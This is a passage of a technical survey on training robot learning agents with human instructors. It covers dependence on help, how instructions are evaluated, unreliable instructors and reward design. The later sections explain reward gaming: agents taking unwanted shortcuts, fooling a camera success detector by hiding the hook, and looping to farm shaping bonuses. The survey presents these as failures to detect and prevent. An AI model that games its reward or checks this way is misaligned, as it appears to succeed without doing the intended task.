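An agent's success rate during training includes the instructor's contribution. Suppose an agent takes the right action 90 per cent of the time at each of ten steps, and one wrong action spoils the attempt. If the instructor handles eight steps, the agent succeeds in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 35 per cent alone. The simplest precaution is to pause training regularly and test the agent by itself. Torrey and Taylor did this every few games, running at least 30 test games with no instructions, learning or random exploration.

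Some ways of building in instructions make the agent more likely to depend on the instructor. Under the directed policy gradient, an order makes the named action certain, so the network learns nothing from that step. If the instructor gives the same order at the same point in every attempt, the agent may never learn what to do there. The instructor can fade the help by answering every time at first, then half the time, then rarely. The agent then has to make some of these choices itself while the instructor is still available. A fixed schedule can fade too quickly for a slow learner, so reducing the help only after the agent passes a test alone is safer.

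Constant corrections can harm learning. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open a drawer using AutoSERL, a system in which a program corrects the arm during training. When the corrections never stopped, the arm's performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse. They attribute this partly to reliance on the corrections and partly to the program mistaking small, careful movements for being stuck. AutoSERL normally turns its corrections off for good after the first successful attempt that needed fewer than ten. Raising that limit to 50 gave worse results because the help ended too early.

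A drop in reward after the instructions stop can have other causes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), people gave a simulated robot arm 100 instructions at the start of training. One person gave almost perfect advice, and that agent's reward was high at first but fell some episodes later. The agent's exploration rate started at 1 and shrank gradually, so it acted almost entirely at random as soon as the advice ended, and its reward might have dropped whatever it had learned. A test with exploration turned off would have shown whether the random actions caused the drop.

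Dependence can also stay hidden until something changes. In the small version of the Nao sorting task, the robot visited only half as many states when Suay restricted its choices. This shortened the training but left the robot with no experience of the states it skipped. If somebody nudges the object or the robot makes an unusual mistake, it may end up in one of those states. The designer can check for this by recording which states the agent reaches without help and starting some tests from unfamiliar positions.

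### Needing less of the person

Several systems from 2026 are designed to reduce the human work needed to train real robot arms. They build on HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the arm and takes over when it goes wrong.

*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of the corrections a person has already given. Its program estimates how much each recorded step would change the randomness of the agent's policy. When it updates the policy, it drops the lowest 5 per cent and the highest 10 per cent of each batch, to exclude steps that would make the policy settle on one behaviour too abruptly and steps that would have almost no effect. Most of the dropped steps come from the person, whose corrections have a much larger average effect than the robot's own exploration.

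Deng and colleagues report 24.9 per cent higher success and 9.3 per cent fewer interventions over ten real tasks. The success figure mixes percentage points with relative improvements, so it has no clear unit. On six tasks, average success rose from 66.7 to 84.2 per cent, a gain of 17.5 percentage points, or 26 per cent in relative terms. On four tasks with another arm, they report a relative improvement of 45 per cent. Two further comparisons, with a different training method, showed an average gain of 6.6 points. Averaging all twelve comparisons, with 17.5 for each of the first six and 45 for each of the next four, gives 24.9.

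The same calculation gives 9.3 for the interventions, apparently in percentage points. On the six tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4 to 50.0 per cent, a relative reduction of 16 per cent. The method is an improvement, but a person still controlled the robot for half the steps.

AutoSERL replaces the person's corrections with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. During each attempt, a short window slides along the recorded path. If the arm is more than two centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the program steers it to that point, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The agent can still improve on the demonstration. In one task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained agent needed 54.

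Liu and colleagues measured how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests. AutoSERL was faster on three of the six tasks, equal on two and slower on one. For example, it needed 35 minutes to hang a spoon on a hook, while HIL-SERL needed 70. HIL-SERL also had 20 demonstrations to start from. But the object and the arm always started in the same positions in these tests, and although AutoSERL doesn't need a person to steer, people still had to label each attempt as a success or a failure.

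When *UniIntervene* detects a steady fall in the estimated value of the robot's situation, it uses recordings of earlier interventions to steer the robot towards a better one. According to *UniIntervene* (2026), most of the burden of training with a person comes from slow, unproductive exploration, and less of it from catastrophic failures. This fits the argument for using an instructor.

Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns when to step in while the robot is learning the task. A scheduler chooses among three options: let the robot's own policy act, steer the robot back to a demonstrated path, or run a task program that plans movements from the positions of the objects. The scheduler learns the value of each option and receives a small penalty for using either kind of help.

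A scheduler like this could keep choosing the reliable helper and never detect that the robot had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore makes the robot act alone for a stretch at regular intervals and compares its progress with the demonstration. The stretches get longer after the robot passes several of these checks in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or becomes unsafe. In a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

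These are the averages over five tasks:

| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL needed a person here because its corrections alone sometimes produced no successes. In one failure, the gripper closed without catching the ring, and AutoSERL steered the empty gripper along the rest of the path. The task program in UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

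The figure of 0.77 per cent counts only the steps that a person controlled, and the robot had much more help than that. People and programs together controlled 56 per cent of the steps during training, slightly more than the person's share under HIL-SERL, with the programs doing nearly all of it. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the expert's knowledge was in code that somebody wrote beforehand, and the count of human-controlled steps leaves out that work.

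It also leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot. The ring task took 82,000 steps, or 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for 0.30 per cent of them, or about 24 seconds. But a person could override the robot for safety at any time. If somebody has to stay within reach of the controls throughout, the task still takes more than two hours of their time.

### Measuring what the instructions saved

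The most direct measure of speed is how many attempts or how much time the agent needs to reach a set level of performance. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) set that level at a 90 per cent success rate, and their agent reached it in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving 18 minutes. The result depends on the level chosen and on how many tests are used to confirm that the agent has reached it. Even 50 successes in 50 tests would show only that the true rate is probably above 94 per cent.

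Performance early in training shows whether the instructions helped the agent avoid its worst mistakes, and final performance shows whether they left it better or worse off. The area under the learning curve, which Torrey and Taylor used, combines learning speed and performance in one number, but it can differ between two agents that finish at the same level. In Moreira's experiment, agents with human instructors collected 59 per cent more reward over 300 episodes than agents without help, but all of them ended up about equally good.

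The measured improvement also depends heavily on which agent is used for comparison. Moreira and colleagues got their 59 per cent by comparing averages over ten agents. When they compared three individual agents with a single unaided one that had done unusually badly, the improvements were 111 to 137 per cent.

A fair test of live instruction gives the comparison agent the same human data. In Moreira and colleagues' study, both kinds of agent filled their memory with 1,000 actions before training. The unaided agent chose all of them at random, while the instructed agent chose 900 at random and took the last 100 from its instructor. Since a person picked 100 actions in a row, the agent in effect received a short demonstration. An agent with 100 recorded actions from a skilled player in its memory might have learned just as fast. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that good examples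 help, but not that live instruction adds anything beyond them.

An evaluation should count robot time and human time separately. If an agent takes ten hours to learn alone and four with an instructor watching, the instruction saves six hours of robot time but takes four hours of the instructor's time. That is worthwhile if the robot is expensive and wears out, but not if the agent learns in a simulator that can run overnight.

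The Nao experiment allows a rough estimate of how much training each message saved. In the small state space, the teacher sent 44 restrictions, which shortened training by 240 seconds, or about 5 seconds each. In the large space, 114 restrictions saved 1,440 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. The difference is smaller when measured in actions, with each restriction saving about 1.2 actions in the small space and 1.5 in the large one. The time saved also depends on the pace of the sessions, and none of these figures is precise because there were so few sessions.

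These figures are also averages. The first few restrictions may have saved minutes and the last few nothing, so someone deciding whether to send another message needs to know how much that message would save. Training several agents with different limits, for example 10, 20 and 40 messages, would show where the improvement levels off.

The total should also include preparation, because a method that learns quickly may save no time overall if a specialist needs a week to set it up. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, pointed out that earlier evaluations had not counted the time and expertise that designers put into making a method work. They asked three experts and 48 computer science students to build their knowledge into learning agents. Most found adding extra rewards the most natural approach, although it has done poorly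 in several comparisons of ways to use advice.

### What a simulated instructor can show

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from experiments in which a program acts as the instructor. Torrey and Taylor averaged at least 30 training runs for every learning curve, which would exhaust a human instructor. A program can also give the same instructions under two different rules, so any difference in learning comes from the rule. Because a program doesn't get tired or distracted, its results give some idea of how well a rule could work under good conditions.

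A simulated instructor shows much less about how a person would carry out the rule. To apply importance advising, the program looks up its value for every action, and to apply mistake correcting, it checks tens of thousands of states without the lapses in concentration a person might have. A simulation can count the states the instructor has to assess but can't measure how tiring the work would be for a person. The set-up is also somewhat circular, since a trained instructor exists only for tasks that some agent has already learned. Tests in which the instructor and agent use different features to represent the game are closer to the human case.

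Moreira and colleagues compared human instructors with a trained program. Agents taught by the program collected 64 per cent more reward than unaided agents, and those taught by 11 people collected 59 per cent more. The difference between the two taught groups was not significant. But the reported p-values match a test that treats the 300 episodes of each averaged curve as independent observations, when there were only about ten agents of each kind. The experiment is too small to show that people and programs are equally good instructors.

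The test was also easy for the instructors. The researchers explained the solution beforehand, and the instructors chose each instruction from four actions with no time limit. They didn't have to judge when to instruct, because under early advising they chose every action until their 100 instructions ran out. By contrast, a person correcting a moving robot has to notice the mistake, decide whether it matters and react before the robot has moved on.

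## Allowing for an instructor who is wrong, late or inconsistent

Well-timed instruction does little good if the instruction itself is poor. Real instructors don't always know the best action, see what the agent sees, know what the agent's body can do, react in time or use signals consistently, yet most of the methods described so far assume that they do.

### Where the assumptions fail

People who know a task can still choose poor actions while steering a robot. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control corrected a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, measured by the return that the best policy could still achieve afterwards. But people tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, so their decision to intervene was informative even when they chose a poor action.

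The instructor and the agent may also have different information. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect that people correcting a robot as it inserted a USB plug acted late or wrongly because their view was blocked. In other cases, the robot cannot represent the reason for a correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier remedy that weights each correction by how well the robot's current hypothesis explains it. This protects the robot from misleading corrections, but it also discounts good ones made for reasons the robot cannot represent.

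An instructor's body also differs from the robot's. According to *ROVE* (2026), people who take over a humanoid robot produce a mix of good and bad movements, and a mismatch at the moment of takeover can cause an abrupt jump and worse behaviour afterwards.

An instructor's reaction time is a problem for any fast agent. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrives.

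### Random errors and repeated errors

How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the instructor repeats it. In the earlier six-step task, an instructor might list three of the ten actions and include the right one only with probability c.

Suppose that the errors are random, so a list that was wrong in one attempt may be right in the next. The agent then picks the right action with probability c/3, which is better than the 1/10 of an unrestricted choice whenever c is above 0.3. Three actions chosen at random would include the right one 30 per cent of the time, so the instructor only has to do better than chance.

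Now suppose that the instructor is wrong about certain states and gives the same wrong list each time the agent visits them. If the agent cannot act outside the list, it can complete a task of H steps only if every list is right, which has probability c^H.

| c | Random errors: average attempts, 6 steps | Repeated errors: chance the task is possible, 6 steps | Repeated errors: chance the task is possible, 50 steps |
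|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 992 | 74% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1,372 | 53% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 46,656 | 1.6% | practically 0 |

When c is 0.95, random errors make the search about a third longer. Repeated errors make the 50-step task impossible 92 per cent of the time, however long the agent trains.

The agent can recover from a wrong list if it is allowed to ignore the instructor sometimes. Suppose it ignores the list one time in ten and chooses from all ten actions. When every list is right, the six-step search now takes about 1,130 attempts instead of 729. When one list is permanently wrong, it takes about 35,000, whereas an agent that always follows the lists would never succeed. With two wrong lists it takes about a million, which is no better than having no instructor, but at a c of 0.95 only about 3 per cent of six-step tasks have two or more wrong lists. So the agent should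 normally be able to override a restriction, and the main reason to make a restriction binding is that a wrong action could do real damage.

An instructor who forbids actions outright should leave a margin for error. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the margin must be 2e if the instructor's estimate of each action's value is off by at most e. The instructor should then allow every action whose estimate is within 2e of the highest. A narrower margin could exclude the best action, because its estimate may be too low by e while another action's is too high by e. If e is 0.1 and the estimates are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, the instructor allows the first two actions and forbids the third. Every allowed action is at most 4e worse than the best, though the losses from a series of such actions can add up to more than that over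 a whole task. People can seldom put a number on e, but they can apply the same principle by forbidding only the actions they are sure are bad.

Asking the instructor the same question again helps only against random errors. If each right-or-wrong label is correct with probability 0.8, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the instructor is instead mistaken about a fifth of the states and always repeats the mistake, the majority of five labels is wrong as often as a single label. Advise, which treats labels as independent evidence, would still multiply the odds in favour of a mistaken action by 4 with each label, and so by 1,024 after five.

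### What makes a good teacher

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, by Cruz, Magg and colleagues, describes an experiment that includes both kinds of error. A simulated robot has to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. The task has 53 states, seven actions and two routes to the end, one longer than the other. The robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ends the attempt, and −0.01 for every other step.

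The researchers trained 100 agents without help and picked three as possible instructors. One specialist nearly always took the short route, and another usually took the long one. The third, which they call a polymath, used both about equally. During training, the short-route specialist's average reward was 0.11 per episode, and the polymath's was about zero.

Only the short-route specialist and the polymath went on to teach new agents, and the polymath was the better instructor. Agents taught by the specialist learned slightly faster than agents without help, but earned about the same reward after 400 episodes. Those taught by the polymath learned faster and earned more. The specialist had never visited some states, so its value estimates there were still their random starting values. It presumably repeated the same error whenever a learner entered one of those states, recommending the same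 arbitrary action each time.

Cruz and colleagues suggest choosing the candidate that has spread its visits most evenly over the states. This measures how widely a candidate has explored but not whether it learned the right action in each state. They also tested only one polymath against one specialist. Still, someone recruiting a human expert could reasonably prefer a person who has dealt with many failures to one who performs the standard procedure perfectly.

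They then varied the instructor's consistency while giving advice at about a quarter of the steps. At a consistency of 0.75, advised agents did not do significantly better than agents without advice. At 0.8 the two groups still performed similarly, and at 0.95 advised agents did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often at 0.75 tended to lower the reward slightly. Agents that ignored most of the advice did better when it was bad. With perfect advice, even an agent that followed it only a quarter of the time did much better than one without help.

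A rough calculation shows why the results are so sensitive. If advice comes at a quarter of the steps with a consistency of 0.75, an agent that always obeys gets a wrong instruction at 6 per cent of its steps. Over 20 steps, 72 per cent of attempts contain at least one wrong instruction, compared with 22 per cent at a consistency of 0.95, and in this task a single mistake can end the attempt. The rewards were also recorded during training, while the agent was still receiving advice, so they reflect both the immediate harm from obeying bad advice and its effect on learning.

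Other tasks tolerate more errors. In the 3D worlds of *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017), advice still helped an agent that learned when to listen, as long as the person was right more than half the time. How accurate the instructor must be depends on how serious a wrong action is and on whether the agent can decline to take it.

### Praise that depends on the agent's skill

An instructor can also change what a signal means without making a mistake. MacGlashan and Ho's team asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. The workers rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it walked through the green squares (bad), took a safe detour (alright) or took the best route (good). In the third it always took the detour.

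The first step of that third episode was therefore the same for everyone. People who had seen the bad dog praised the step as an improvement, giving it an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the alright dog or the good dog criticized it as a lack of progress, giving it averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

An algorithm that adds up labels handles this badly, because early praise and later criticism of the same action cancel out. MacGlashan and colleagues instead model feedback by the advantage function,

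A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average value of the actions the agent currently takes in that state. Suppose that three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +0.5. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, V is about 1 and the middle action's advantage is −0.5. The advantage of the best action shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, which fits the observation that people give less feedback as training goes on. The trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain in stages is following the same pattern.

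Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's feedback, f, as the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and the last term is the direction to move them to make action *a* more likely. For example, a softmax policy might give three actions probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). If the agent takes the second action and the person responds with +1, an update with a learning rate of 0.3 changes the probabilities to (0.44, 0.37, 0.19). To allow for the person's reaction time, COACH applies the feedback to an action from several steps earlier and, with decaying weight, to the actions before it. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum.

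A trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between two objects. TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed target for each action, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In one case, the robot had learned to stay still through many rapid rewards. One more reward for staying still was smaller than the total of those earlier rewards, so it lowered the target and the robot drove off. The trainer was one of the researchers and the results are qualitative, so they show that COACH can work on a robot but not how much better it is than TAMER.

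The dog experiment covered only evaluative feedback. An instruction such as "turn left" is less prone to this problem, because the best action does not depend on how well the agent has been doing. An instructor might still name an easier action for a beginner.

### Takeovers at inconsistent moments

When a person takes control from a robot, they supply corrective actions and also signal that something looked wrong. *RLIF* (2023) describes a method that learns from this signal alone, so it doesn't need the corrections to be good, but it does need them to start on time. If an operator reacts a second late to a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the penalty falls on an action ten steps after the mistake.

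Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of a pretrained robot model failing at a range of tasks, and two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The operators only watched, and after the first viewing they knew what was coming, so people controlling a live robot may well be less consistent.

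GAINS gives the agent +10 for success and −1 for the action just before a takeover. The same action in the same state doesn't always lead to a takeover, so GAINS estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Before each move, it samples several candidate actions from the policy and picks the one with the highest average return over its worst outcomes. Suppose one action returns 9 half the time and 1 the other half, while another always returns 4.8. The first has the higher average, 5, but it averages only 3.3 over the worst 70 per cent of outcomes, so GAINS picks the second.

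In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrective actions, so the effects of bad timing could be separated from those of bad movements. GAINS reached 94 per cent success on a long box-arranging task, well above RLIF and HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that largely copied the corrections did about as well, which makes sense when a reliable program supplies them. On two real-world tasks, GAINS exceeded 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes.

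Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. But none of the comparisons varied only the timing. A fuller estimate of the returns also helps when rewards are sparse, so some of the improvement may not come from handling inconsistent operators. Caution can also hurt learning, because an operator who steps in too readily teaches the agent to avoid good behaviour.

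### Copying only where the instructor is steady

An agent that learns from the corrective actions themselves has to decide how closely to copy them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that operators move in much the same way when picking up a decorative knot, but vary a great deal when hanging it on a small hook. Their algorithm, SiLRI, fits a model of the operator's usual action, h(s), and its spread, then trains the policy to reduce

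[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × (distance between π(s) and h(s))²] / [1 + λ(s)]

The weight λ(s) varies by state, growing when the policy differs from the operator by more than the spread allows and shrinking towards 0 otherwise. When λ is 4, copying has four-fifths of the total weight, and when λ is 0, the agent follows only its own value estimates.

On the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100 per cent after an hour, while a method that only imitated the corrections fell to 40 per cent as poor ones accumulated. In another task, a version of SiLRI with a fixed weight of 0.5 also started quickly and then got worse. Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block. SiLRI reached about 74 per cent with little difference between the two, while pure imitation averaged 63 per cent and varied much more. This comparison used only one training run per operator.

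Reliability can also vary within a single movement. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, worked with a pretrained robot model that proposes each action from camera images and a sentence. When a person corrects the proposal, BEE learns how large the correction usually is for each joint, and how much it varies. It then limits how far the policy may stray from the predicted correction, using the average over all joints of

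(policy's action − predicted correction)² / (spread of the corrections)²

In the task of plugging in a phone charger, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the steadiest, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much in the steadiest joint.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2 per cent success, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next-best method in the main comparison. The largest gain was in hanging up a packet of snacks, where success rose from zero with the original model to 85 per cent with BEE. Replacing the separate joint limits with a single limit for the whole action sharply lowered success on the snack task but made no difference on the charger task, where success was already close to 100 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are rare.

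SiLRI and BEE both treat consistent actions as a sign of quality, which is sensible only if the operator's errors are random. If an operator always approaches the hook from the same awkward angle, the actions vary little, so both methods would keep the agent closest to the operator where it should deviate. The agent can detect such a repeated error only through the environment reward.

### Surpassing the instructor

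To become better than its instructor, an agent needs a reward that doesn't depend on the instructor's opinion, enough exploration to find a better behavior, and a learning method that lets it keep that behavior even when the instructor advises otherwise. Many methods don't meet the last requirement.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a cautious instructor who stays behind a slow car when the agent tries to overtake. If the instructor takes over whenever the two disagree, the agent never completes the manoeuvre and never learns whether overtaking would earn a higher return. They prove that this rule limits how far the return during training can rise above the instructor's own, as well as how far it can fall below it.

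Their alternative is for the instructor to take over only if the agent's choice would lower the expected return by more than a threshold, ε. The return during training can then be at most ε / (1 − γ) below the instructor's, with no limit on how far it can rise above it. With an ε of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5. In their experiments, agents went on to earn more than their imperfect instructors. But the instructors were programs, whose values a network could estimate. The estimate is also calculated as if the instructor acts from the next step onwards, so if the cautious driver would abandon the manoeuvre halfway, starting to overtake still gets a low value.

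A lasting penalty for departing from human actions can have the same effect as a takeover. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a "fence" around the actions people have taken in similar states. The agent follows its value estimates without penalty inside the fence, and the algorithm pulls it back if it strays outside. The method succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of attempts at five real tasks and took 18 to 63 minutes of training to reach 90 per cent success. The fence lets the agent refine what people do, but prevents it from adopting a better way of doing the task that nobody has shown it.

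The evidence that robots surpass their instructors is mostly about speed. With GAINS, the robot finished both real tasks in fewer steps than people had needed in their demonstrations, and SiLRI did so on some precise tasks, such as inserting a USB plug. However, the instructors were at a disadvantage, because people are slow and clumsy when they work through a remote control.

### A bad instructor or a slow learner

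An agent can estimate its instructor's consistency, C, by comparing the instructor's labels with its own experience. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extend Advise in this way. The algorithm starts with a C of 0.5. It combines the labels with the agent's own policy to find P, the probability that the labelled action is the best one, and then updates its estimate:

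C = [P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels] / total number of labels

It repeats the two steps until C settles. Suppose an action has four "right" labels and one "wrong". If the agent's policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, C rises to 0.74 after one round and settles at about 0.8. If the policy gives it 0.1, C settles at about 0.2 with the same labels. C also settles near 0.2 for a new agent with three equally likely actions, so the agent mistakes a good instructor for a bad one.

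To prevent this, the algorithm weights each estimate by the number of labels in that state and the size of the agent's action values there. While all the values are 0, the estimate gets no weight. In a task with sparse rewards, the agent therefore can't judge its instructor until it has found some reward, although it depends on the instructor most before then. Optimistic initial action values would defeat this safeguard, because they are large before the agent has learned anything.

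In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated instructors, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent's estimates of their consistency all converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than one that assumed 0.8 for every instructor. An instructor with a consistency of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent can reverse a label that is usually wrong. Reversing works less well for instructions. If an instructor always names a wrong action from a choice of ten, the agent can rule out only the named action, unless the errors follow a pattern, such as confusing left and right.

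A low estimate of the instructor's reliability may mean that the instructor is bad, but Yamagata and colleagues point out that it can also result from how the designer set up the states, actions or reward. The agent may also not have learned enough yet. Showing the instructor some of the same states again a day later separates random errors from fixed beliefs. If a second instructor who has not heard the first one's answers agrees with the first and disagrees with the agent, the problem is more likely to be in the agent or its reward.

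Where the task is easy to reset, the designer can settle a dispute over two actions by trying each one repeatedly from the same state and counting how often it leads to success. The instructor should keep giving instructions until each attempt ends, because an agent that cannot yet finish the task alone would fail even after a good first move, making the instructor's advice look wrong.

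## Checking that the reward describes the task

An agent can detect a mistaken instructor only by comparing the instructions with its reward. If the reward is wrong, a good instructor will look mistaken. A designer therefore needs to know where the reward comes from and what it measures before trusting an agent that has learned to ignore its instructor.

### Three sources of reward

| Source of the reward | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
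|---|---|---|
| A program or sensor scores the task, and the instructor only speeds up the search | The behaviour people want scores highest, even against behaviour nobody thought of | The agent ends up with a shortcut, however good the instructions were |
| The person gives all the reward | The person keeps watching, can see what matters and uses the signals as the algorithm expects | The agent learns whatever the person happened to reward |
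| The agent infers the reward from what the person says or does | The agent's model of the person is roughly right and can represent what they care about | The agent pursues an aim the person doesn't have |

Advise and action biasing rely on a programmed score, while TAMER and COACH take all their reward from a person. Some systems mix the two. In the simplest mixture Najar and Chetouani describe, the agent is trained on the sum of the person's reward and the environment reward, and that sum may no longer describe the task. If a finished cake earns the agent 1 and each word of praise earns it 0.5, three words of praise earn more than the cake. According to Bignold and colleagues, people's habit of praising more than they punish leads agents to favour the person's reward over the environment's.

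### When the instructor's influence fades

Suppose the environment reward gives 8 points for the intended route and 10 for a shortcut that nobody wants. The instructor recommends the intended route, and the program adds 3w to its value when the agent chooses, where w is a weight that falls from 1 to 0. At first the intended route is worth 11, so the agent takes it. It prefers the shortcut once

8 + 3w < 10

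which happens when w falls below two thirds. If w falls evenly over 300 episodes, that is at about episode 100.

Now suppose the reward is right, but the instructor recommends a route that earns a reward of 8 instead of the intended route, which earns 10. The sums are the same, so the agent drops the bad advice at the same point. Fading removes the instructor's influence just as reliably when the reward is wrong as when the advice is wrong.

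The learning curves also look alike, because the score rises from 8 to 10 in both cases. Only somebody watching the agent can tell whether it has improved. The program could save the attempts in which the agent ignored the instructions and scored higher, and the designer could show those to the instructor.

The switch can also come much later than the arithmetic suggests, because the agent has to find the shortcut first. If it explores at random one step in ten, has four actions to choose from and needs three particular exploratory moves in a row, it will find the shortcut about once in 64,000 passes. An agent that keeps learning could therefore pass every test after the instructions stop and still change its behaviour later. A designer can look for such shortcuts by training a copy of the agent in a simulator, without instructions and with much more exploration.

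Keeping the weight above two thirds permanently would hold the agent to the intended route. The Newtonian agent, which never overrules a stored instruction, works in much the same way. But the instructions then become part of the task, and the agent keeps following bad ones too. If the designer knows about the shortcut, it is simpler to lower its score or forbid it.

### When the success detector is wrong

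On a real robot, the environment reward often depends on a program that detects whether an attempt succeeded. HIL-SERL, for example, uses a program that classifies camera images. It matters whether the program's errors are random or repeated, as it does with an instructor's errors.

If a detector randomly accepts 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes, an untrained agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will receive about 11 rewards over those attempts, 10 of them false. An instructor who raises the true success rate to 30 per cent reduces the share of false rewards to about 2 per cent. Random errors slow the agent's learning, but the agent can't learn to exploit them because they don't favour one kind of failure over another.

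Repeated errors are more dangerous. If the detector reports success whenever the gripper hides the hook from the camera, the agent can earn the reward every time by hiding the hook, while hanging the object up properly might work only 80 per cent of the time and take longer. An instructor can delay the agent's discovery that hiding the hook works, but with enough exploration the agent will come to prefer it. Something similar happened in the StarCraft battle, where many agents learned to save points by getting killed quickly, even with advice.

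Somebody should therefore watch a random sample of the attempts that the detector passed. If all 30 attempts in a sample are real successes, the share of false successes among the passed attempts is probably below 10 per cent. The sample should come from late in training, after the instructions have stopped, because an agent that has just begun to succeed has had little time to find the detector's weaknesses.

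### Bonuses that create loops

Turning instructions into extra reward can change the task, even when the original reward is right. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, from work by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for making progress. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward without ever reaching the goal.

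The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Let the goal be worth 5 points and five steps away, with a bonus of 1 for each step towards it and a discount factor of 0.95. An agent that walks straight there collects

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + (0.95⁴ × 5) = 8.6

An agent that steps forwards and back for ever collects a bonus on every other step:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3

It does better still, at 11.6, by walking four steps and then going back and forth just outside the goal.

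In this example, the agent finishes the task if the bonus is reduced to below about 0.57. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.10, because an endless loop is worth more to an agent that gives more weight to future rewards. A bonus that fades over time also breaks the loop eventually.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built a similar trap in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, with a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Those are the only moves it needs, but over 100 episodes, the agent with the bonus took longer and longer to reach the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 50 points, and the reward for reaching the goal was very small by comparison.

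The same kind of bonus did much less harm on cart pole, where it rewarded the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This is presumably because the agent can only keep collecting the bonus by keeping the pole up, which is the task.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot create such loops. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

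F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the environment reward. Moving to a better state earns something, and moving back costs something. Over an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with every later state, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the attempt ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) The total depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so for every action

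Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

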